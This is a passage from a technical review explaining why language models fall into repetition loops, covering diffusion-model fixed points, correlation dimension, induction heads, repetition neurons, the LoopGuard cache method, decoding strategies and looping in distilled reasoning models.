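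Tacheny's experiment shows that the prompt strongly affects which pattern appears. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, and not the model, controls the pattern, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't rule out that the model matters too. Other models given identical prompts have settled into very different patterns.

### A fixed point measured in a diffusion model

The most direct measurement of a contracting fixed point comes from ELF, a language model that uses continuous diffusion and is not autoregressive. ELF starts from random noise and refines the whole text at once over a series of steps, choosing tokens only at the end. At each step it predicts the finished text as a list of vectors, which becomes part of the next step's input. Because this feedback is numerical, researchers can study it with calculus.

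The main tool is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. When the input and output are single numbers, the Jacobian is the slope. If the rule is u → 0.9u + 1, the fixed point is 10 and the slope is 0.9, so each step reduces the distance to 10 by a tenth. A slope above 1 would increase the distance, making the fixed point unstable, like the marble on the upturned bowl.

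When the state consists of many numbers, its deviation from a fixed point can shrink at different rates in different directions. Suppose the deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step in one direction and 0.3 in another. After ten steps, 35% of the original deviation remains in the slower direction and less than 0.001% in the faster one, so the process approaches the fixed point almost along a single line.

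Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, looked for an attracting fixed point in ELF. They stopped the refinement 85% of the way through, held everything except the feedback constant, averaged the prediction over all positions in the text, and applied the update 200 times. The relative change per update fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, so the prediction had almost stopped changing. The largest factor they measured in the Jacobian was below one, which means that small disturbances shrink.

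One direction also came to dominate as the text became repetitive. 40% of the way through, the two slowest directions shrank at about the same rate, and 3.2% of four-word sequences were repeats. At 80%, the factor for the slowest direction was three times that of the next, and repeats made up 11.6% of four-word sequences.

Interventions provide much stronger evidence than patterns in transcripts that the feedback causes repetition. Switching off the feedback cut repeats in finished texts from 7.2% to 0.1%, but also lowered the grammar score from 80 to 52. Removing only an estimated "repetition direction" reduced repeats from 7.3% to 4.5% with no loss of grammar.

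However, the fixed point comes from a simplified system that applies the same update 200 times. In normal use, ELF takes 64 steps, and its other inputs change at every step. The direction that Zhang and colleagues removed also only partly matched the slowest direction, with a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experiment shows that the feedback contracts near the observed states, but it doesn't show that the whole process converges to one fixed point.

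Convergence to a fixed point can help or harm the text, depending on where the fixed point lies. *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) also repeated ELF's update with the other inputs held constant, at an earlier stage of refinement. Over three rounds the text improved, with "they to change" becoming "they can change" and words that fitted the context replacing mismatched ones.

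None of this carries over directly to autoregressive models. ELF's feedback happens before it chooses any words, so the feedback cannot come from copying earlier tokens. An autoregressive model feeds back tokens, which are discrete. A small change in the scores usually leaves the greedy choice unchanged and occasionally switches it to another token, so the map from one text to the next has no useful derivative.

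### Degenerate text has a lower dimension

Another approach borrows a measurement from chaos theory and applies it to the model's predictions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of every next-token probability at each position in a text. This turns the text into a sequence of points, one per position, with one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary. They then count the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other, S(ε), and find the exponent d for which:

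S(ε) ∝ ε^d, as ε becomes small

The number of pairs of points closer than ε scales as ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. For points spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves the number of pairs, so d is 1. On a flat surface, it cuts the number to a quarter, so d is 2. Nearby points are places in the text where the model predicts much the same continuation, so a low dimension means the text keeps returning to similar situations.

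For encyclopaedia articles, well-trained models gave a dimension of around 6.5. Randomly shuffled text scored above 10, and explicitly repetitive text averaged 1.83. The researchers also had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately poor answers to 20 questions, which another model then measured:

| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
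| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It falls for repetitive and bland text but rises for incoherent text, whereas the dimension falls for all three. Whether the dimension falls for incoherent text may depend on the kind of incoherence, since shuffled words have a very high dimension.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse onto a lower-dimensional attractor. The GPT-4o answers can't show such a collapse, because GPT-4o was asked to write them badly. A low dimension is a property of the finished text, and a person who copied one line a hundred times would presumably produce low-dimensional text too.

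A further experiment comes closer to showing an attractor. Eight models continued a list of random names, which should stay unpredictable. When the models were given 512 tokens of names, the dimension of their continuations ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B to 8.89 for Yi-1.5-34B and correlated almost perfectly with their scores on a separate test of long-text writing. Some models therefore lose variety as they write. But nobody disturbed the text to see whether it would return to the low-dimensional state, so calling that state an attractor remains an interpretation.

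### Where "attractor" is only an analogy

The mathematics fits conversations least well, because the context keeps growing. When GPT-5.2 repeated "Grades are local", the context for the tenth repetition contained the nine earlier ones, so the output was at a fixed point while the state kept changing. Treating the last message as the state is reasonable only if the older text hardly affects the reply. Researchers could test this by deleting the early part of a conversation and checking whether the next message changes.

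The definitions describe long-run behaviour, but the experiments are also short. A two-step cycle can be completed at most seven times in fifteen rounds of paraphrasing. Tacheny therefore makes no claim about behaviour beyond 50 steps, and Ko and Geiping, whose debates lasted 20 turns, call their endpoint regions attractor-like only by analogy.

Finally, studies of meaning rely on embeddings, which discard information. Two texts can have nearly the same embedding and lead to different replies, so the current position in embedding space does not determine the next one. A path may also seem to stop while the text is still changing in ways the embedding does not capture. Tacheny argues that the results hold for any similarity measure that ranks pairs of texts in the same order, but a different embedding may well rank them differently. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding is a better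 check, and Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern when they did this.

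## Why does repeating a phrase make the next repetition more likely?

When two copies of GPT-5.2 kept sending "Grades are local", each message became part of the context for the next. Each occurrence of a phrase in the context tends to make another more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement. This helps explain why a loop continues, but not why a model first repeats itself.

### Sentences repeated by hand

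Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, then repeated a sentence in its context up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token at each repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

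When a model loops on its own, a sentence might recur simply because it was likely all along. Pasting the repeated sentences into the context instead tests whether repetition itself makes them more likely.

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the average probability of the sentence's tokens at each repetition. They also measured the share of tokens that had become more probable than at their first appearance, and the winner rate, which is the share that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

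The experiment used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in each set. With further copies, all three measures rose almost without interruption and then levelled off. The effect also appeared in the random strings, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense.

When repeated, sentences that were more probable to begin with increased in probability faster and levelled off at a higher value. This matters for self-conditioning because a model has given high probability to the text it generated, especially under greedy decoding.

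These averages overstate how likely a whole sentence is to recur. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Models probably learn this effect from ordinary text because copying is usually a good prediction there. Names, titles and set phrases recur throughout an article. Whole sentences almost never repeat back to back (about 0.02% of the time in the Wikipedia data), so the model sees very few examples of a repetition that ought to stop.

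Xu, Liu and colleagues supplied such examples with DITTO, a method that continues training on artificially repeated sentences and rewards the model for making each token half as probable as in the previous copy. A token with probability 0.8 should fall to 0.4, then 0.2. After this training, probabilities dropped quickly with repetition instead of rising. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 22%. In human text, only about 1% of four-word sequences are repeated, so much repetition within sentences remained.

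An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. One version cut repeated sentences to 0.05%, lower than DITTO did, but self-reinforcement persisted under this kind of training. So a model that rarely loops can still have trouble leaving a loop once it starts.

### How a loop can last for ever

A simple example shows how self-reinforcement changes the odds. Suppose a model has written a phrase and has a probability of 0.10 of repeating it. The odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. Suppose also that each repetition adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which multiplies the odds by about 2.72. After n repetitions, the probability of another is:

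p(n) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−n))

| Repetitions so far | Chance of another | Chance that the loop never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the chances of all the repetitions still to come. The product stays above zero because the chance of stopping shrinks so quickly. From the fifth repetition onward, the chances of stopping add up to only about 0.09, so the probability of ever stopping from that point is no higher than that.

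If the chance of stopping stayed constant, the loop would always end. A phrase with a fixed 0.99 chance of recurring has only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 repetitions. Even a falling chance of stopping may not keep the loop going forever. If the chance of stopping after n repetitions is 1/(n + 1), the chance of getting through the first N is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. If the chance of stopping is instead 1/(n + 1)², half of all loops that reach one repetition never end.

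Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the phrase's probability levels off, which is evidence against a literally endless loop. If it levels off at 0.99, sampling from the full distribution will break the loop after about 100 more repetitions on average.

Top-p sampling and greedy decoding remove this escape. Each token is at least as probable as the whole phrase, so in the example, by the fifth repetition top-p sampling with p = 0.9 can no longer leave the loop unless the probabilities later fall. Greedy decoding gets stuck by the third, because each token's probability is then above one half.

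### Recent models and the position of the next word

The same rise appears in newer models when the next word comes directly after the repeated text. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single noun up to 30 times in the input to two Qwen2.5 models and ModernBERT, a model that fills in blanks. The noun's probability rose, then levelled off by about 20 copies.

The result changed when a new sentence began after the copies and the model had to predict a word inside it. In 12 of 13 models, the noun's average probability peaked before 30 copies and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 0.22 after three copies to 0.065 after 30.

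Wang's main statistic makes the fall look more universal than it is. It compares each word's probability at 30 copies with its highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, so the drop can never be negative. A positive average in all 13 models was therefore almost guaranteed. The average curves are better evidence, and in one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the curve was still rising at 30 copies.

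Self-reinforcement is thus mostly a tendency to continue a pattern, and it raises a word's probability more in some contexts than in others. Identical messages, such as "Grades are local", continue a pattern exactly. A favourite word that appears in a new sentence each time may gain little from its earlier uses, although the evidence for this comes from bare lists of nouns, which are not much like conversation.

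Speech models show a related effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports tests on two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often both models repeated it. In PersonaPlex, one of the two models, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

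### How an induction head copies

The best-understood explanation involves attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives weights to earlier positions and brings information from them to the current one. An induction head does this in a way that continues patterns. Take the context "Grades are local. Grades":

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "are" now carries a record that "Grades" preceded it.
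2. At the second "Grades", the induction head matches the current token against these records and gives most of its weight to "are".
3. It brings the identity of "are" forward and raises the score of "are" as the next token.
4. Once the program has added "are" to the text, the same steps raise the score of "local".

The worked example used log-odds because raising one token's score by 1, with the other scores unchanged, adds exactly 1 to its log-odds.

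Attention weights must add up to 1, which suggests why each further copy of a phrase makes another repetition more likely and why the effect levels off. Suppose a matching position gets 20 times the weight of any other, the context has 100 unrelated tokens, and the phrase is five tokens long. Each copy adds one match and four other tokens. With one copy, the match receives 20/(20 + 104), or 16%, of the attention. With five copies, the matches together receive 45%, and with 20 copies, 69%. Their share never exceeds 20/24, or 83%, however many copies there are.

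Real induction heads match this sketch to varying degrees. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer. One head attended mainly to the latest copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them. Only the second kind gains much from extra copies in the way just described.

A loop of one identical token can also break down by itself. Models typically give unusually high attention to the first token of a text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the first attention layer cannot distinguish that first token from a long run of identical tokens. The model then gives the whole run abnormally high attention and stops repeating the token.

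Induction heads form in both small and large models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that when these heads form during training depends on batch size and context size but not on model size. Their presence alone is therefore unlikely to explain why different models settle into different patterns.

### Repetition neurons

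After attention has moved information between positions, feed-forward layers process each position separately. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked in these layers for neurons that become more active during a loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the first repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after.

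A few neurons, mainly in the middle layers and the last layer, became more active as the loop continued. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons drive copying, but they did not test the two groups separately.

Switching the neurons off as a group when a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in texts that had not looped made many of them loop. In one example, Gemma 2B finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying, and not just words that are easy to repeat.

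Hiraoka and Inui estimate that these neurons cause roughly 30% of repetition. That figure is hard to interpret because other parts of the model may take over when the neurons are turned off, and the neurons may themselves be passing on a signal from attention heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that repetition neurons often come after induction heads in the model's processing and amplify their copying signal, which supports the second possibility.

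Switching on random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer than switching on the repetition neurons. Disrupting a model in almost any way may therefore make it repeat itself. This could also explain the repetition in other experiments, such as those in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), where steering the internal activations of Qwen and Gemma models raised their repetition rates.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes experiments that switched off attention heads at the moment a loop began. Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Switching off random heads reduced it somewhat, and switching off a larger share of induction heads brought it back up. The researchers conclude that only a few heads are responsible, which would explain why switching off more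 brings little further benefit, but not why repetition increases again.

Another way to test the circuit is to prevent it from developing. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained models without counting their errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, so training did not reward copying. These models were much worse at repeating random tokens. They also repeated themselves less in natural text, so copying contributes to ordinary loops as well as artificial ones.

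### Two kinds of repetition

Models may also be able to loop without induction heads, which would explain why repetition returns after those heads are heavily damaged. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes two mechanisms. One is a copying circuit of attention heads and neurons that forms late in training. In the other, which appears very early and has no dedicated circuit, attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks, and the model falls back on repetition.

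The evidence comes from experiments on Pythia models, which are available from many stages of training. The experiments used two kinds of prompt, ordinary text and text that already contained repeated sequences. Pythia-1.4B went into a loop on every prompt that contained repeated sequences and on 82.5% of the ordinary texts.

The two kinds of loops produced similar-looking output but differed inside the model. In the copying condition, the model's certainty started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, as a few attention heads became active. In the loops from ordinary text, certainty was high from the early cycles, many heads were active, and much of the attention went to uninformative tokens.

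With several cycles already in the context, the copying loops mostly kept the same wording, even when sampling allowed many alternatives. The loops from ordinary text also kept repeating, but the repeated text changed more.

The evidence is stronger for a separate copying circuit than for a fallback. Attention may collect on line breaks because a head has no useful token to attend to, which would make it a result of the loop rather than its cause. To test this, one would have to redirect that attention and check whether the loop stops. The two kinds of loop also became more alike in later cycles, so a loop might begin as a fallback and continue by copying. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, both kinds already relied on the same two heads.

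### Breaking a loop by removing the copies

If copies in the context sustain a loop, deleting them should break it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoopGuard* on two tasks that reliably cause loops. The model had to produce strictly formatted data from long news articles in one task, and repeatedly draft, correct and expand its text in the other. During the loops, some attention heads stayed fixed on a short stretch of recent text.

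LoopGuard works on the cache, which stores a program's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It monitors recent output for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of tokens predicted with near certainty. When these signs persist, it deletes the repetitive stretch from the cache but keeps the opening instructions, a thin sample of older text and some recent text.

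Under greedy decoding, 93.5% to 100% of runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B ended in a loop when they used an ordinary cache, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% when they used LoopGuard. This comparison favors LoopGuard because a run can count as a loop only if it comes close to the 2,500-token limit, and runs with LoopGuard usually stopped much earlier. But the text did become more varied. On the data task, Qwen's outputs averaged about 700 distinct tokens with LoopGuard, up from about 215, even though they were little more than half as long.

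The timing of the deletions mattered as well:

| Version | Runs ending in a loop | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0 |
| Constant deletion | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| Deletion after a run of near-certain tokens | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 |

Even the full version of LoopGuard had to intervene almost five times per run, so repetition tended to return after a deletion, which is the second test of an attractor. The evidence is imperfect because LoopGuard may have left part of the old loop in the cache, and a new loop could involve a different phrase. Still, it comes from repeated disturbances during generation, which studies of conversations mostly lack.

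The copies of the phrase in the context reinforce the loop. Xu, Wu and colleagues say that reusing the cache does this, which is misleading for an ordinary cache because it gives the same results as computing everything again. Some programs save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention. This makes loops worse, since in a loop those are the repeated tokens. With one such method, the loop rate on the drafting task rose from 93.5% to 99.8% for Qwen and from 94.7% to 100% for Llama.

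LoopGuard detects repeated wording, so it can miss text that repeats the same ideas in different words.

### Can copying explain a shared theme?

An ordinary induction head matches tokens, so it cannot by itself explain why a conversation keeps returning to topics such as consciousness or governance in new sentences. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy meaning. These "concept induction heads" attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

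Feucht, Todd and colleagues switched off the concept heads and the token heads separately in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the concept heads, the models became worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without the token heads, they could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. The separation was clear in three models and less clear in Pythia.

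With 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 7B was asked to copy a sentence. It kept the meaning but changed the wording and order, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". A model can therefore reproduce an idea from its context without repeating the words.

Wang's experiments also show that related words can make one another more probable. When Wang replaced the repeated noun with words of similar meaning, the total probability of its synonyms rose to between 0.10 and 0.16 in three next-token prediction models, while the noun itself stayed at about 0.03 or below. A conversation full of words about gratitude could make other such words more probable, even if no single word recurs often.

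Neither experiment measures whether a theme reinforces itself. Feucht, Todd and colleagues gave the models copying or translation tasks, and Wang used a fixed block of related words. Researchers would have to express one idea in different words 1, 2, 5 and 20 times to show that themes reinforce themselves, and check whether the next message becomes steadily more likely to continue the idea. They could then switch off the concept heads during self-play and see whether the conversation still settles on its usual subject.

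Even a positive result would not explain why a conversation settles on a particular theme. Copying preserves what is already in the context, but Ko and Geiping's debates began close together and moved towards regions typical of each model. Similarly, some of Anthropic's safety tests began with harmful tasks and ended in spiritual language. Copying could keep such a theme going once it appeared, but something else must have introduced it.

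## What starts a loop in the first place?

Self-reinforcement acts only on a phrase that is already in the context, so something else must produce the first repetition. Different researchers have attributed this to the way programs choose tokens, the statistics of language, the training data and, most recently, errors in what models learn.

### Always choosing the most likely token

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

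| Method | Texts that loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search tracks several continuations at once and returns the most probable one. It loops less often than greedy decoding partly because it tends to produce shorter texts. Every row used the same model, so the method of choosing tokens alone raised the loop rate from almost zero to three-quarters.

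A better search for probable text would not help prevent loops, because human text is less probable, token for token, than the repetitive text that beam search finds. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but that sequence comes up only 0.6% of the time, and a typical sequence contains several tails. Human writing likewise regularly includes less likely words, which greedy decoding never picks.

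Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that the training objective is to blame instead, because it leads models to give too much probability to repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues' figures offer some evidence against this. If GPT-2 gave too much probability to loops in general, sampling from its full distribution should produce more loops than people write, but it produces slightly fewer. This evidence is limited because full sampling also fills the context with odd words, so the model seldom reaches the predictable contexts where loops tend to begin.

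Decoding can only be part of the explanation, though. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when its lead is slight, but this produces a loop only if that token often repeats earlier text. The later accounts are attempts to explain why it does.

### Words that many other words lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before. It defines a word's inflow as the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to it. If four words lead to "the" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its inflow is 1.4. Text easily returns to a high-inflow word, so Fu and colleagues conclude that language itself causes repetition.

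Their measure of repetition is:

R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) / m^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of probabilities of moving from one word to another, and m is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of returning to each starting word after 2k steps, which represents going round a loop of k words twice. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so m is 1, nothing shrinks the later terms, and R can be infinite.

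The theory links inflow to R only through an upper limit. A higher limit allows more repetition but doesn't show that more occurs, so the evidence that inflow increases repetition has to come from experiments. Fu and colleagues merged strongly linked pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and trained a model on Wikipedia text. Repeated snippets made up 29% of its output, compared with 32% to 41% for the usual sampling methods without merging.

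A later experiment suggests that the merging instead worked by removing repetition from the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, merged only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated within a sentence. These covered 8% of the training words instead of 31%, yet the benefit was nearly as large. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

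### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues split each of five datasets into six parts by how repetitive the texts were, then trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Repeated word pairs were also more than ten times as common in the output as in the training text.

Sorting texts by repetition may also sort them by subject or style, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They trained one model on a full dataset but hid repeated word sequences from its attention 60% of the time. In a comparison model, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

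| Wikipedia text | Repeated word pairs | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repetitions hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

Two other datasets, of legal documents and web pages, gave similar results. This is strong evidence that models learn to repeat from ordinary repetition in their training data. It is weaker evidence about how loops start, because the measure counts all repetition without separating the first repeat from later ones. Hiding earlier copies also removes the examples from which a model learns to copy, so it may mainly have stopped loops from continuing.

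The rise in perplexity shows that the repetition was useful. In a sample of 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia, about half were grammatical and a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of". The remaining quarter were specific to the article's subject, and these were the only pairs whose predicted probability fell noticeably when the earlier occurrence was hidden. A model without this tendency to repeat would be worse at staying on a subject.

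Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different instruction data. A set with few repetitions cut repeated word pairs in the output from 48% to 15%, while a set made from Wikipedia, with nearly twice as many repetitions, raised them to 54%. The two sets differ in much more than repetition, so the comparison only suggests that repetition in the data caused the difference. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

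### Why small reasoning models loop more than their teachers

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these models on the 60 problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

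Some of these models are students, trained by distillation on text written by a larger teacher model. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. The table gives the results under greedy decoding, along with those from a looser definition.

| Model | Same 30-gram 20 times | Same 10-gram 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% | 74% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | 64% |
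| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

The strict definition matters because nearly all the extra responses that the looser one caught were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Moderate changes to the strict definition did not affect how the models ranked.

If a student model learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop as often as the teacher. But the student OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%, so the student's probabilities must differ from the teacher's in a way that favours loops. Pipis and colleagues call such differences errors in learning. This reasoning holds whatever the teacher's text contains, but it doesn't show what the error is.

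Most of the models tested looped more often on harder problems, which suggests that difficulty may help start loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The exact gap is uncertain because each group has only 20 problems and repeated greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical. The exceptions were two Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy problems because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it.

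### When the right step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could turn errors in learning into loops. They call one risk aversion, although it doesn't require the model to have any attitude toward risk.

Suppose a teacher takes the right step towards a solution with probability 0.7 and otherwise does something easy that leads back to the same point, such as restating a fact. The easy step is always the same. The right step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell it from four others, each of which is right equally often in other problems. If q₀ is the probability the student gives to the easy step and q₁ to q₅ are those of the other five, its average training loss is:

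−0.3 log q₀ − (0.7/5) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅)

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when each one equals its weight in the formula. The easy step gets 0.3 and each of the others gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. In general, if the easy step has probability p and there are n indistinguishable steps, Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives p for the easy step and (1 − p)/n for each of the rest.

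Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step, even though the teacher took it only 30% of the time. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this, because splitting the remaining 70% evenly among them gives each about 23%, which is less than the easy step's 30%. If the easy step returns the model to the same decision, the model takes it again.

The student still assigns a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward, and greedy decoding fails to choose a forward step only because it compares the options one at a time. The argument therefore works only if the options have different first tokens. This limits how far the proposition applies to ordinary text, where a step is many tokens long and decoding goes token by token. If all five forward steps began with "Next", that word would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would choose it.

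To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model on walks through small graphs, with each node a single token. A start node leads to a hub with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At each node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because the model has to know where a branch ends before entering it.

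Under greedy decoding, the model often bounced between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared and almost every walk succeeded. The loops returned in smaller models. On a version of the task with short branches, a twelve-layer model never jumped back from the hub, a two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This fits the finding that smaller reasoning models loop more.

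These loops did not depend on self-reinforcement. In one version of the task, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant no matter how often the model had already done so. It rose towards 1 only when one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop. So under greedy decoding, a loop can start and continue without becoming more likely to continue with each repetition.

Pipis and colleagues found something similar in a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B. On a contest problem about sorting letters into pairs, it kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. They cut its text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it greedily five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the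 teacher's continuations and one of the student's. So the student gave too little probability to making progress, but the test doesn't show that it had spread this probability over steps it could not tell apart, which the proposition requires.

### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

In the worked example, the formula for temperature gives these chances at each decision:

| Temperature | Easy repeated step | Right step |
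|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

Raising the temperature makes long loops rare, but the chance of the right step stays far below the teacher's 70%. Even with unlimited temperature, the six options would be equally likely, so the right one would have only a 17% chance. If each wrong step eventually leads back to the decision, the student needs about seven attempts on average to take the right step at temperature 1, while the teacher needs fewer than 1.5.

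In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the trained model's walks at temperature 1 were also longer than a perfect learner's, averaging 67.4 steps compared with 24.6. The model reached the goal within the length limit 72% of the time, while the perfect learner nearly always did. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students likewise wrote longer responses than their teacher, even though most of their loops had disappeared.

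### Small errors that last

Loops also formed when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end and went back to the start if it was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only a few hundredths, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. Its top choice stayed the same on 80% of successive visits to the start, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the errors had varied independently.

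Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The model entered its most-visited branch about 12 times per walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time. With sampling, the success rate rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. A higher temperature worked well here because the model's probabilities were already almost right.

Pipis and colleagues doubt that copying the earlier choice explains why the preference lasted, because the model's second choice also tended to stay the same (on 60% of successive visits), and greedy decoding does not pick the second choice. However, a branch that now ranks second may have ranked first on an earlier visit, so copying could still play some part.

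The researchers removed these loops by changing the training walks. They lowered the probability of each branch already tried by 0.1 and divided the difference among the untried ones. After one failed attempt, the tried branch had a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.225 each, a gap too wide for such small errors to reverse. Under greedy decoding, the model then never entered the same branch twice.

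When OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count numbers divisible by 22, it made an algebraic mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the error in all five greedy attempts. Later in the same text, the student got stuck listing combinations of digits, and when the teacher took over there, it also looped in all five attempts. By then the context contained several rounds of repeated reasoning, which may be enough to make a model continue a loop it would not have started.

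### Circling in meaning before wording

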